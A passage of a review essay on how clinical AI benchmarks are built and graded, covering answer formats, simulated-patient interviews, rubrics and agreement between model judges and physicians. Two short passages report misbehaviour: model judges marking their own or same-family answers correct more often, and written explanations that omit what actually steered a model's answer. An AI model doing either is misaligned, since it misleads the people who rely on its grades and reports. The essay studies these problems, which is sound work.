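The smallest model scored 17 points higher with free text than with a forced letter, while Gemma 12B scored 10 points lower. Qwen also scored lower with free text, but the difference was not statistically significant. In nearly every case where a Gemma model was right in only one format, its two answers were one triage level apart. Gemma 4B typically chose the letter B, a visit in the next few weeks, when its free-text answer was C.

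When the answer options were shuffled, Gemma 4B did not keep choosing B, so a simple preference for that letter doesn't explain its answers. All three models mostly followed the meaning of the options, choosing the same level of care as before in 64% to 83% of the shuffled runs. Yet shuffling raised Gemma 4B's accuracy by 15 points, nearly to its free-text score. Its preference for certain levels of care seems to lower its accuracy when the options run in the usual order from mild to severe, but the experiment doesn't show why. A benchmark that used only that order would have made Gemma 4B look much worse at triage than it was. The order explains little for the other two models.

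The team also tested whether conditional answers could explain the gap. They gave the judges a fifth label, "deferred", for an answer that never commits to one level and makes its recommendation depend on information it asks for. Gemma 12B gave such an answer to a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure. A reading over 180/120 meant the emergency department now, one between 140 and 180 meant a clinic that day or the next, and anything lower could wait a week or two.

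Both judges classed only four of Gemma 12B's 60 answers as deferred, two of Qwen's and none of Gemma 4B's. A clinician considered three of Gemma 12B's four appropriate. According to the paper, all four had counted as correct when the judges could choose only from the four letters, so they could not have lowered the free-text score. In the appendix, however, both judges had labeled the blood-pressure answer B, while the key accepts only C or D. But one case in 60 would not account for a 10-point gap.

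The 4 deferred answers in 60 and the 60% of answers that were conditional in the replication aren't directly comparable, because the models and definitions differ. "See a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if it gets worse" is conditional but not deferred, because it gives a triage level. A fifth label would therefore fit few of the answers that the replication's judges marked as C, though a level for "today" might fit more.

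These findings don't establish a cause, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, and a feature can be active without affecting the answer. To test for a causal role, the team removed the three features most closely associated with the letter format from Gemma 4B. In a separate test, it pushed the model's internal numbers away from their letter-format pattern and towards their free-text one. At most 2 of the 60 answers changed, and neither change affected whether the answer was correct. But both interventions were small. Removing the features altered the numbers by about 0.4% on average, and the strongest push altered them by less than 7%, so the lack of a larger effect doesn't rule out a causal role. The team next plans to copy the internal state at the moment of decision from one format into the other and see whether the answer changes with it.

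## Whether exam scores carry over to cases that unfold step by step

A fourth position is that the answer options matter less than the finished vignette, because the model does not have to gather the information or decide when to stop. The conditional advice in the triage experiments is consistent with this view, since much of it depended on facts the models did not have.

### Removing the options and the vignette separately

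Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, tested both explanations on the same cases. Their framework, CRAFT-MD, used 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. In one condition, the model read the vignette. In the other, it interviewed a second language model, which played the patient and used the vignette to answer questions in everyday language. The first model then gave its diagnosis by choosing from four options or in free text.

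| Model | Vignette, options | Conversation, options | Vignette, free text | Conversation, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 48.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B (v2) | 63.7% | 42.6% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.5% | 31.9% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study design is still useful. Removing the options from the vignette lowered GPT-4's score by 33.4 points, while replacing the vignette with a conversation lowered it by 19.3. Removing the options also had the larger effect of the two changes on the other three models, which seems to count against the fourth position.

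Lucky guesses distort this comparison, however. A model that learns nothing from the patient still scores about 25% by guessing among four options, so multiple-choice scores understate the harm done by a poor interview. After the earlier correction for guessing, GPT-4's two multiple-choice scores become 76.0% and 50.3%. Using a conversation then lowers its score by 25.7 points, and removing the options lowers it by 27.4. The two drops are also nearly equal for Mistral, but the conversation causes the larger drop for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

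Faulty questions probably also exaggerate how much accuracy drops when the options are removed. Johri and colleagues found that some vignettes fitted several diagnoses once the options were gone. On the skin cases, dermatologists got 86% right with options and 87% without, although they were unsure about many cases that came without a picture.

Two further conditions suggest why the conversations went badly. GPT-4 scored 13.3% in free text when given only the patient's opening complaint, so its follow-up questions roughly doubled its score, to 26.4%. When the team condensed each conversation into a single paragraph, the score barely changed, at 27.2%. Having to piece facts together from a dialogue therefore made little difference, and GPT-4's main problem was missing information. Some of that information may have been unavailable, because the prompt told models to ask about symptoms, past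 history, medications and family history but did not mention examinations or tests.

### Newer models interviewing simulated patients

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with fifteen newer models and 1,387 cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Removing the answer options lowered scores by 10 to 26 points. Free-text scores fell by another 13 to 39 points when the models had to interview a simulated patient instead of reading a complete case record. Kimi K2.5 scored highest in conversation, at 42%, down from 72%.

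Three resident physicians also interviewed the simulated patient on 60 difficult cases. They averaged 48% correct in about 7 turns, while five of the models, not including Kimi K2.5, averaged 27% in about 12. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that models tend to stop too early, but they count any interview of fewer than 20 turns as early, and the physicians did better than the models with shorter interviews. The models' choice of questions seems a more likely problem than the number they ask.

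The team also examined 943 wrong answers from three of the models. In 30% of them, the model had never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or recommended a general work-up, even though it had gathered enough evidence to commit to a diagnosis. The test required a single diagnosis, so the output format explains part of the accuracy that models appear to lose in conversation.

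### The same case as a file and as an encounter

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026) separates these causes more cleanly, because the models answer in free text throughout. It turns 1,000 NEJM case reports into simulated encounters. The model being tested starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. On each of up to 50 turns, it can question the patient, request an examination or test, or give its diagnosis. One language model plays the patient from a script, and another looks up test results in the original report. If the real doctors never did a test, its result is unavailable.

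In the comparison condition, the same model receives the patient's whole script and every test result at once. The table shows how often each model's diagnosis was right or partly right. In the last column, each model diagnosed the patient from the encounters conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer.

| Model | Complete file | Own encounter | GLM's encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
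| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model scored 25 to 37 points lower when it had to gather the evidence itself than when it was given the complete file. GPT-6 Luna ranked first with the complete file but third when it interviewed patients, so anyone choosing a model for interviews by the first ranking would have picked the wrong one. GPT-6 Luna used nearly all of its 50 turns, so the limit may have cut some of its encounters short. In general, though, encounters that ended in a wrong diagnosis were not shorter.

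Ravenda and colleagues attribute most of the loss to poor information gathering. This is convincing for the three weakest models, which recovered 65% to 71% of their loss when given transcripts of GLM's encounters, but less so for GPT-6 Luna, which recovered only a quarter. But the transcripts also included GLM's written interpretations of X-rays and other images, so the three weakest models had help interpreting the evidence as well as finding it.

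The remaining gap could be due to information that GLM also failed to request, but the complete file has another advantage. It contains only tests that the treating doctors thought worth doing, and some of the results point directly to the diagnosis. A biopsy report gives the model the finding and also shows that somebody suspected a disease that needed a biopsy. The list of tests can therefore hint at the diagnosis, much like a list of answer options.

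### When a correct diagnosis is not enough

A model can also reach the right diagnosis after an incomplete assessment. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated encounters written by clinicians. Each case lists topics the model must ask about and actions it must take, such as ordering a particular test. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly and raised 89.9% of the required topics. It met every requirement in only 29.4% of cases, which was still the highest share of any model.

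The strict rule explains much of that low figure. A typical case has four required topics and five required actions. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each would meet all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). A low pass rate therefore doesn't mean most of the assessment was missing, although a single omission can matter a great deal to a patient.

Conversation did not always lower diagnostic accuracy here. GPT-5.4 scored 12.9 points higher in the encounters than when given a one-page intake summary, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 34.5 points lower. The summary contained the patient's history but apparently no test results, so models could learn more in the encounter. DeepSeek V4 Pro's questions covered 87.8% of the required topics, nearly as many as Claude Opus 5's, so poor questioning is unlikely to explain its lower score. It completed all the required actions in only 13.8% of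 cases, so it may have struggled with the software tools, including the one for recording a diagnosis.

### What an 80% failure rate means

One of the most widely reported results of 2026 also depends on strict scoring. It comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), the study of 21 models and 29 staged cases mentioned earlier. The cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and the questions covered the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and management. The models did not choose what to find out, because they received the next part of the case whatever they answered.

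Every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but fewer than 40% of the final diagnosis questions (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* also reported that the models failed to produce an "appropriate" differential more than 80% of the time.

That wording is too strong, because the questions were select-all-that-apply items and Rao and colleagues counted anything short of an exact match as a failure. A model that named six of seven possible diseases failed, just like one that named none.

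If a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently, it gets all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), a failure rate of 83%. At 95% accuracy per disease, the failure rate is 34%. These invented numbers roughly reproduce the reported gap, although accuracy per disease differs by only 15 points. The models' overall accuracy in the study, which must include partial credit, was between 81% and 90%.

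Even on the partial-credit measure, the models scored about 21 points lower on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis. But we can't tell from the failure rate whether they settle too early on a single answer, because choosing too many diseases also counts as a failure. The team also left optional reasoning settings off, so the models might have done better in normal use.

The study introduced a summary measure called PrIME-LLM, which plots a model's accuracy on five types of question as a five-sided shape and divides its area by that of a perfect score. If the five accuracies, in order around the chart, are *r*₁ to *r*₅, the score is

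(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5.

Rao and colleagues prefer PrIME-LLM to plain accuracy because it separates the models more widely, with scores from about 0.64 to 0.78. Most of that extra spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.8 on everything gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.64, and one with 0.9 gets 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), so PrIME-LLM adds little information beyond accuracy here.

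### Why scores from different tests can't be subtracted

In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge but 45% to 69% on tests of practice. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness.

The difference between the exam and practice ranges doesn't show how much performance drops in real practice, because the practice scores measure different things. The 45.8% on DiagnosisArena is for diagnosing difficult published cases, the 69.7% on MedAgentBench is the share of tasks completed in a simulated hospital record system, and the 60% on HealthBench is for conversations graded against rubrics. The tests also differ in difficulty and in the models they included. Gong and colleagues did not pool the results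 because of these differences.

The review's categories are also loose. Its category for tests of practice includes MedBullets and a set of Swedish licensing questions, though both consist of exam questions.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, put three kinds of task into one benchmark, Med Evidence Bench. Ten models correctly answered 97.5% to 99.7% of 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines. On 852 short scenarios that required free-text answers, they earned 29% to 66% of the available points. On 365 real laboratory reports, where they had to notice the problem themselves, they earned 18% to 45%.

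Zhao and colleagues warn that the three levels differ in format, scoring and the information supplied, so difficulty alone may not explain why scores fell. The scoring of the laboratory reports included points for naming the guideline behind a conclusion, usually a Chinese one, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation. Models earned 16.5% of the points for matching findings to evidence in this way, compared with 36.6% of those for applying the evidence correctly.

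The laboratory reports offer a more informative comparison because both scores come from the same answers. The models earned 77% of the points for spotting the relevant information but only 16% of those for recommending the next steps that physicians had specified. A multiple-choice question that asks only which result is abnormal would not reveal that weakness.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

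The encounters described so far all used simulated patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a scenario and imagined having the symptoms it described, then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to help, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

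When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as the people using the models on the level of care and better on the conditions.

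The answer format can't explain this gap, since models and people answered the same two questions. In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below 94.9%, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. Participants then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and people were not good at telling which ones to keep.

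The trial dates from 2024, newer models may ask better questions, and the participants were not ill. But the results show a limitation of simulated patients that probably still applies. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its scores for choosing the level of care were only weakly related to people's scores, and its scores for naming conditions were unrelated to theirs. MedQA scores on matching topics didn't predict people's results either. The encounter benchmarks can therefore measure how well a model interviews a cooperative patient, but they may overestimate how well it would do with the public.

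### Real patients before a clinic visit

A system built to lead the interview has done much better. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training, but it is instructed to keep a running differential diagnosis and a list of missing information, which it uses to choose its next question. The diagnosis in the patient's chart eight weeks later was in AMIE's differential in 90% of cases and among its first three diagnoses in 75%.

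Evaluators who did not know the source of each answer found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of their differential diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

These patients were easier to interview than the general public. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, and people with mental health complaints or more than one main complaint, and everyone had to use a computer rather than a phone. A physician watched every chat. The clinic's doctors could also read AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis in the chart. Even so, the study is good evidence that a current model built for the job can take a useful history from real people.

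### How much of the gap comes from the answer format?

Models' diagnostic scores seem to fall more when they have to gather the information than when they lose the answer options. In the experiments that removed only the options, at most about 25 points of the drop reflected missing ability, and the estimate based on *ROUNDS* was about 12. In *Hx2Dx*, scores fell by 25 to 37 points although the output format stayed the same. The comparison is rough because the NEJM cases are harder than exam questions and the complete files contain cues. But even if those cues explained a third of the loss, about 17 to 24 points would remain.

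This supports the fourth position, at least for models that have to interview patients. It matters less for a model that reads a case a doctor has already worked up, because that task is reasonably similar to reading a finished vignette. In Bean's trial, where members of the public used a chatbot, the loss was even larger for naming conditions, at about 60 points, but only about 12 points for choosing the level of care.

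The output format still affects the score after a good interview. For the same 100 conversations, AMIE's accuracy was 75% when only the first three diagnoses counted and 90% when the whole list counted.

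## Whether free-text and structured answers can be graded reliably

AMIE's score depended on how many of its diagnoses counted, and every test without a lettered answer key requires similar grading choices. Defenders of fixed answers object that these choices make free-text scores unstable. They can cite the triage replication, where two model judges differed on under-triage, and MR-Bench, whose designers chose multiple choice because their own judges' scores differed so much.

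### What a grader compares the answer with

The simplest way to grade free text is to have a program count the words it shares with a reference answer. This works badly because "this is not a pulmonary embolism" shares nearly all its words with "this is a pulmonary embolism". *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* (Liu and Kolachalama, 2026) tested such measures on seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. The scores often correlated weakly or even negatively with the models' accuracy.

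A model judge does better if it has a reference to compare the answer with. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, had ten medical experts write step-by-step explanations for 500 difficult questions. Experts then scored twelve models' explanations. When GPT-4o-mini was given the experts' explanation, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model being scored. Without it, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.27, and GPT-4o-mini's scores were far too high, averaging 0.82 to 0.91 for models that the experts scored between 0.45 and 0.76.

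Expert grading took about 62 hours on average, while grading with GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents. But a cheap model can be too weak to grade reliably. Three Llama models with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored one model's explanations between 0.70 and 0.89, while larger models scored them between 0.52 and 0.55.

Researchers still use panels of clinicians as the standard for checking judges, although clinicians also disagree with one another. In Jiang and colleagues' review of rubrics, an early tool for grading the reasoning in doctors' notes had reliability coefficients of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means that raters give identical scores, and a revised version reached 0.84. Careful design can therefore make human raters much more consistent, at least when they grade notes written by other doctors.

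### One short answer through a rubric

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each criterion in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical rubric benchmark, as a statement with a positive or negative number of points and a label for whether the answer met it.

Suppose a model is asked about the breathless woman from the earlier example and replies, "Probably a pulmonary embolism. Get a CT scan today." An invented rubric might grade this answer as follows.

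| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names pulmonary embolism as a likely cause | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Names at least two other possible causes | 5 | No | 0 |
| Asks about leg swelling, earlier clots or pregnancy | 5 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a suitable next test | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Makes clear that the case is urgent | 6 | Disputed | 0 or 6 |
| Sends her home without a test | −8 | No | 0 |

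The score is the points earned divided by the maximum of 30. One grader thinks "today" conveys urgency and gives 20 points, or 67%. Another thinks it could mean this evening and gives 14, or 47%. They agree on five of the six criteria, but their scores differ by 20 percentage points. On a benchmark with thousands of answers, such differences partly cancel out unless one grader is consistently stricter.

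The weights matter as much as the labels. *GAPS* (2025), which generates its own rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench because people set the weights by hand, without a stated reason for ranking one point above another or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. The same criticism applies to the invented rubric, where only judgment makes an embolism worth 8 points and a question about her legs worth 5.

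### Nine model judges and ten German physicians

In July 2026, Philipp and colleagues compared model judges with physicians on 3,800 German questions from medical students' flashcards, each with one blank to fill. Five models supplied the missing word or term. Ten physicians and nine model judges, including those five, then labeled each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. Both the physicians and the model judges could see the flashcard's own answer.

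All ten physicians graded a shared set of 200 questions. Pairs of physicians gave the same label 84% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa removes it:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. Only 13.6% of Gemma 3 4B's answers were right. Two graders who marked 13.6% of them correct at random would agree 76.5% of the time, so even 90% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.57. The physicians' average kappa, over all five models' answers, was 0.61.

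Each physician's agreement with the majority of the other nine averaged a kappa of 0.709. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model judge, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, while GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.616 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.327. A majority vote of the best combination of five judges raised the kappa by only about 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct about 4 points less often. In five of six cases, judges also marked answers from another model in their own family correct more often, by 4 to 12 points.

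These figures may overstate favoritism because the comparison doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency. A judge that scores every model's answers 10 points higher than its peers do would appear to favor itself by 10 points. To isolate favoritism, the team would have to compare each judge's leniency towards its own answers with its leniency towards other models' answers.

Favoritism harms a ranking more than random mistakes do. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A true gap of 5 points between two models then shrinks to 4 points, and a researcher needs about 56% more questions to detect it. But if the judge gives the weaker model an extra 8 points, that model can come out ahead, and more questions only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Philipp and colleagues recommend choosing judges from a different family than the models they grade, where possible.

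Physicians' median abstention rate rose with question difficulty, from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers, and the two most accurate never did. A hospital or laboratory can't use abstentions to decide which grades a physician should check if the judge never abstains.

The study supports using a strong judge to grade short answers against a reference answer. It doesn't show that the same judge can grade a management plan, because the German answers were usually a word or two long.

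### HealthBench and how well its judge agrees with physicians

HealthBench tests much longer answers. OpenAI built it in 2025 with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Its seven themes include emergencies, uncertainty and global health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, reports that each is worth between −10 and 10 points.

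OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1, used as a judge, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge's macro-F1, the average of its scores for "met" and "not met" labels, was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for the judge and 0.681 for the physicians.

Matching the physicians is a modest achievement here, because they often disagreed. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 labels from 186 of the physicians across 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. If every case had two graders, as most did, the physicians' kappa would be about 0.36, well below the 0.61 for one-word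 answers in Germany. Random labels at the same 77% rate would earn a macro-F1 of about 0.5, so 0.709 is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. How strict each grader was explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the criterion explained 15.8%. They treat the remaining 81.8% as specific to the case, but some of it must be real differences in quality, since one reply may meet a criterion that another fails. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversations raised the odds of disagreement about 2.5 times, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little, though the effect explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

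Disagreement was highest for criteria on whether the reply should have sought more context (30%), followed by those on emergency referrals (26%). These are among the parts of a decision that critics most want tests to include. Free text lets a model ask a question or tell a patient to go to the hospital, but physicians are then less likely to agree on whether it did so properly.

The agreement figures also cover only the 34 "consensus" criteria that apply across many conversations. They are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

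### Scores change with the grader

*MeditronFO* (2026) used a different grader in place of GPT-4.1. Under the new grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria but higher on the full benchmark and its hard subset, even when it used less reasoning than in OpenAI's runs. No single correction could therefore convert one grader's scores into the other's, and *MeditronFO* compares models only under the same grader. This makes it hard to compare today's scores with those from 2025.

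In April 2026, OpenAI released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, covering consultations, medical writing and research. According to *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (The Decoder), GPT-5.4 scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to make models fail, and that the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

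That selection should have worked against the model, which makes its lead more impressive. But a rubric that awards points for each item covered may favor longer replies, and busy physicians tend to write less than a language model does. GPT-5.4's replies met more of the criteria, but the score doesn't measure how much of that lead would remain if all the replies were the same length.

Other developers have changed how they produce the rubrics or the cases. LiveMedBench generates its rubrics automatically and collects new cases every week, so that models are less likely to have seen them. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes LiveMedBench and industry benchmarks for pathology reports and clinical trial documents. In the industry benchmarks, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the gap between leading models. Such penalties are one way to offset the advantage of long replies.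 The rubrics in *EvidenceAgentBench* are one author's drafts and still await review by physicians.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly senior physicians, grade the same replies from 23 model runs on 250 cases. Agreement was poor (a macro-F1 below 0.6) on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the most agreement, but on about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An average agreement figure can therefore hide that the grades for some models are much less certain.

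### What a rubric can miss

A longer reply about the breathless woman could list pneumonia and a heart attack, ask about her legs, order a chest X-ray and stress that the case is urgent, without mentioning an embolism. It would earn 22 of the 30 points, or 73%, and score higher than the short reply that named the right disease.

Jiang and colleagues report a real example of this problem, from a study in which Ismail and colleagues wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. More than half of the essential criteria were ones that no model met. Jiang's team therefore proposes capping the total score whenever a reply leaves out something critical. With a cap of 40%, the reply that never mentions an embolism would score lower than the short one. The team would also score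 completeness and correctness separately, because a reply can cover most of a checklist and still contain serious errors.

The review divides clinical reasoning into six parts. Existing tools cover two reasonably well: summarizing the patient's problem, and reasoning about the differential and treatment. Newer, narrower tools test whether a model can follow a patient's record over time, express the right amount of doubt, and change its answer when a decisive fact changes. No rubric in the review tests the sixth part, which is noticing that a later entry in the record overrides an earlier one, such as when a biopsy has disproved last month's diagnosis.

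The sixth part is whether the written explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, which a rubric can't measure from the text alone. Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased prompt can steer a model's answer without the explanation mentioning the bias. Afolabi and colleagues tested a model's medical reasoning by removing its steps one at a time and checking whether the answer changed. Only about 10% of the steps made a difference, and removing a step improved the answer about as often as it harmed it.

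This is weaker evidence of made-up explanations than it sounds. If two steps mention the same low oxygen level, removing either one may not change the answer, even if the model relied on the oxygen level. The study also covered only three models and used multiple-choice questions. But it does show why a grader who credits a good explanation should not assume it records how the model decided. This matters more to a hospital that wants to predict how the model will behave with the next patient than to a doctor who only needs advice to check.

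Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, accept this limit and score only the reasoning expressed in a reply. Their rubric has seven areas, including factual accuracy, reasoning over time, uncertainty and safety, each graded from 1 to 5, with a separate flag for dangerous errors. Nobody has yet tested whether two raters would give the same grades.

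Their review suggests turning such scales into yes/no items for automated grading, since Lee and colleagues found that this raised agreement among twelve model judges. So the most repeatable way to grade a model's free-text answers is to have the judge answer a long series of yes/no questions about them.

### Ranked diagnoses and stated probabilities

Structured answers take less work to grade because the model is told where to put each part of the decision. But a program that records only the correct disease's rank in a list treats all wrong diseases alike, though some are much closer to the truth than others.

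H-DDx, one of the frameworks behind Jiang and colleagues' proposed rubric, instead scores differentials hierarchically. A simple version uses ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which sorts diseases into chapters, blocks within chapters, and single categories. If the woman has a pulmonary embolism, the scorer can count how many of the three levels each guess shares with that diagnosis.

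| Guess | Same chapter? | Same block? | Same category? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Pulmonary hypertension | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 |
| Heart attack | Yes | No | No | 1/3 |
| Pneumonia | No | No | No | 0 |

This method gives credit for near misses without asking a judge how near they are. But ICD-10 groups diseases largely by organ system, while a doctor cares about what would happen to the patient. Pneumonia gets no credit, although it is reasonable to consider in someone with chest pain and low oxygen. Pulmonary hypertension gets two thirds of the credit, although a model that stopped there might miss a clot that could kill the patient that day. A scorer could weight diagnoses by danger, but that would bring back the judgments that *GAPS* objects to in rubrics.

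The answer key also needs to be a list of diagnoses. If it contains only the final diagnosis and the scorer penalizes extra diseases, a careful differential diagnosis will score lower than a lucky guess that names one disease.

Stated probabilities are easy to grade with the Brier score once the true diagnosis is known, and a program always gives the same result. A single patient's score is not very informative, however, because calibration can only be measured over many cases. Structured answers also still need a human or automated judge to decide whether "PE" and "blood clot in the lung" are the same entry, but matching short terms like these is the easier task that the German study tested.

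### Key-features questions

Medical educators use key-features questions, which present a case and ask only about the few decisions that the outcome depends on, especially those that candidates tend to get wrong. Candidates write a few words or choose from a long menu, and the instructions limit how many answers they may give.

For the breathless woman, the examiner might ask for up to three diagnoses to exclude today and up to three facts to establish first. A candidate who names an embolism and asks about earlier clots gets credit for both. The limit of three prevents candidates from scoring well by listing every chest disease. Some examiners also give no credit for a question if the candidate chooses something dangerous.

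This avoids the worst fault of the invented rubric, because points for routine steps can't make up for missing the embolism. The answers are also short enough for a judge to match. But the examiner still writes a complete case and decides which steps are critical, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognize that it has reached a critical step.

### Script concordance tests

A script concordance test asks how a new finding should change a judgment. A question about this woman might begin, "You are considering a pulmonary embolism. You then learn that her left calf is swollen." The candidate chooses from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change. There is no single correct answer. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question, and the credit for each choice is

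credit = (panelists who made that choice) / (panelists who made the most popular choice).

Suppose that of ten panelists, one chooses −1, two choose 0, five choose +1 and two choose +2. An answer of +1 then earns full credit, an answer of 0 or +2 earns 0.4, −1 earns 0.2, and −2 earns nothing.

A program can score this fixed-answer test at no cost. The test still measures how a doctor's opinion changes as evidence arrives, which ordinary multiple choice does not, and it allows for reasonable disagreement. Designers of fixed-answer tests can therefore ask for more than a final diagnosis.

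McCoy and colleagues applied the method to language models in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study collected 750 validated questions from ten international datasets and compared ten leading models with medical students, residents and attending physicians. Scores rose with clinical experience. Even models built for reasoning scored substantially lower than on conventional multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom chose 0, which McCoy's team interpreted as overconfidence.

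The gap between scores on the two kinds of exam is hard to interpret because 100% means something different on each. On the example question, the ten panelists would average only 68%, since half of them did not choose the most popular answer. A model that scores 68% on such questions could be doing as well as a typical expert. Comparing a model's score with those of physicians who took the same test is more informative than comparing it with scores on the other kind of exam.

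The extreme answers are better evidence of a problem. A model may revise its estimate too much after one finding, or it may use "much more likely" for smaller changes than doctors do. Asking for a probability before and after the finding would help distinguish these explanations. The scoring also rewards caution, because if a panel rarely chooses −2 or +2, a candidate who never does so will gain points without understanding the cases any better.

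Panels are expensive to assemble, and small ones produce crude scoring keys. ER-Reason, a benchmark built from emergency department notes, has 787 questions in this style and 2,555 physician annotations, or about three per question. If two of three doctors choose +1 and the third chooses +2, an answer of +2 earns half credit because one doctor chose it.

### Costs and reliability by format

The table brings together the formats and the figures available for each. The kappa for rubrics is the estimate calculated above from HealthBench.

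| Format | Cost of grading | Repeatability | Agreement between graders | Parts of the decision it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Almost none | Same reply, same score | No grader needed, if the key is sound | One judgment, without its probability |
| Single best answer | Almost none | Same reply, same score, under a fixed rule for finding the letter | No grader needed, if the key is sound | A choice from someone else's differential |
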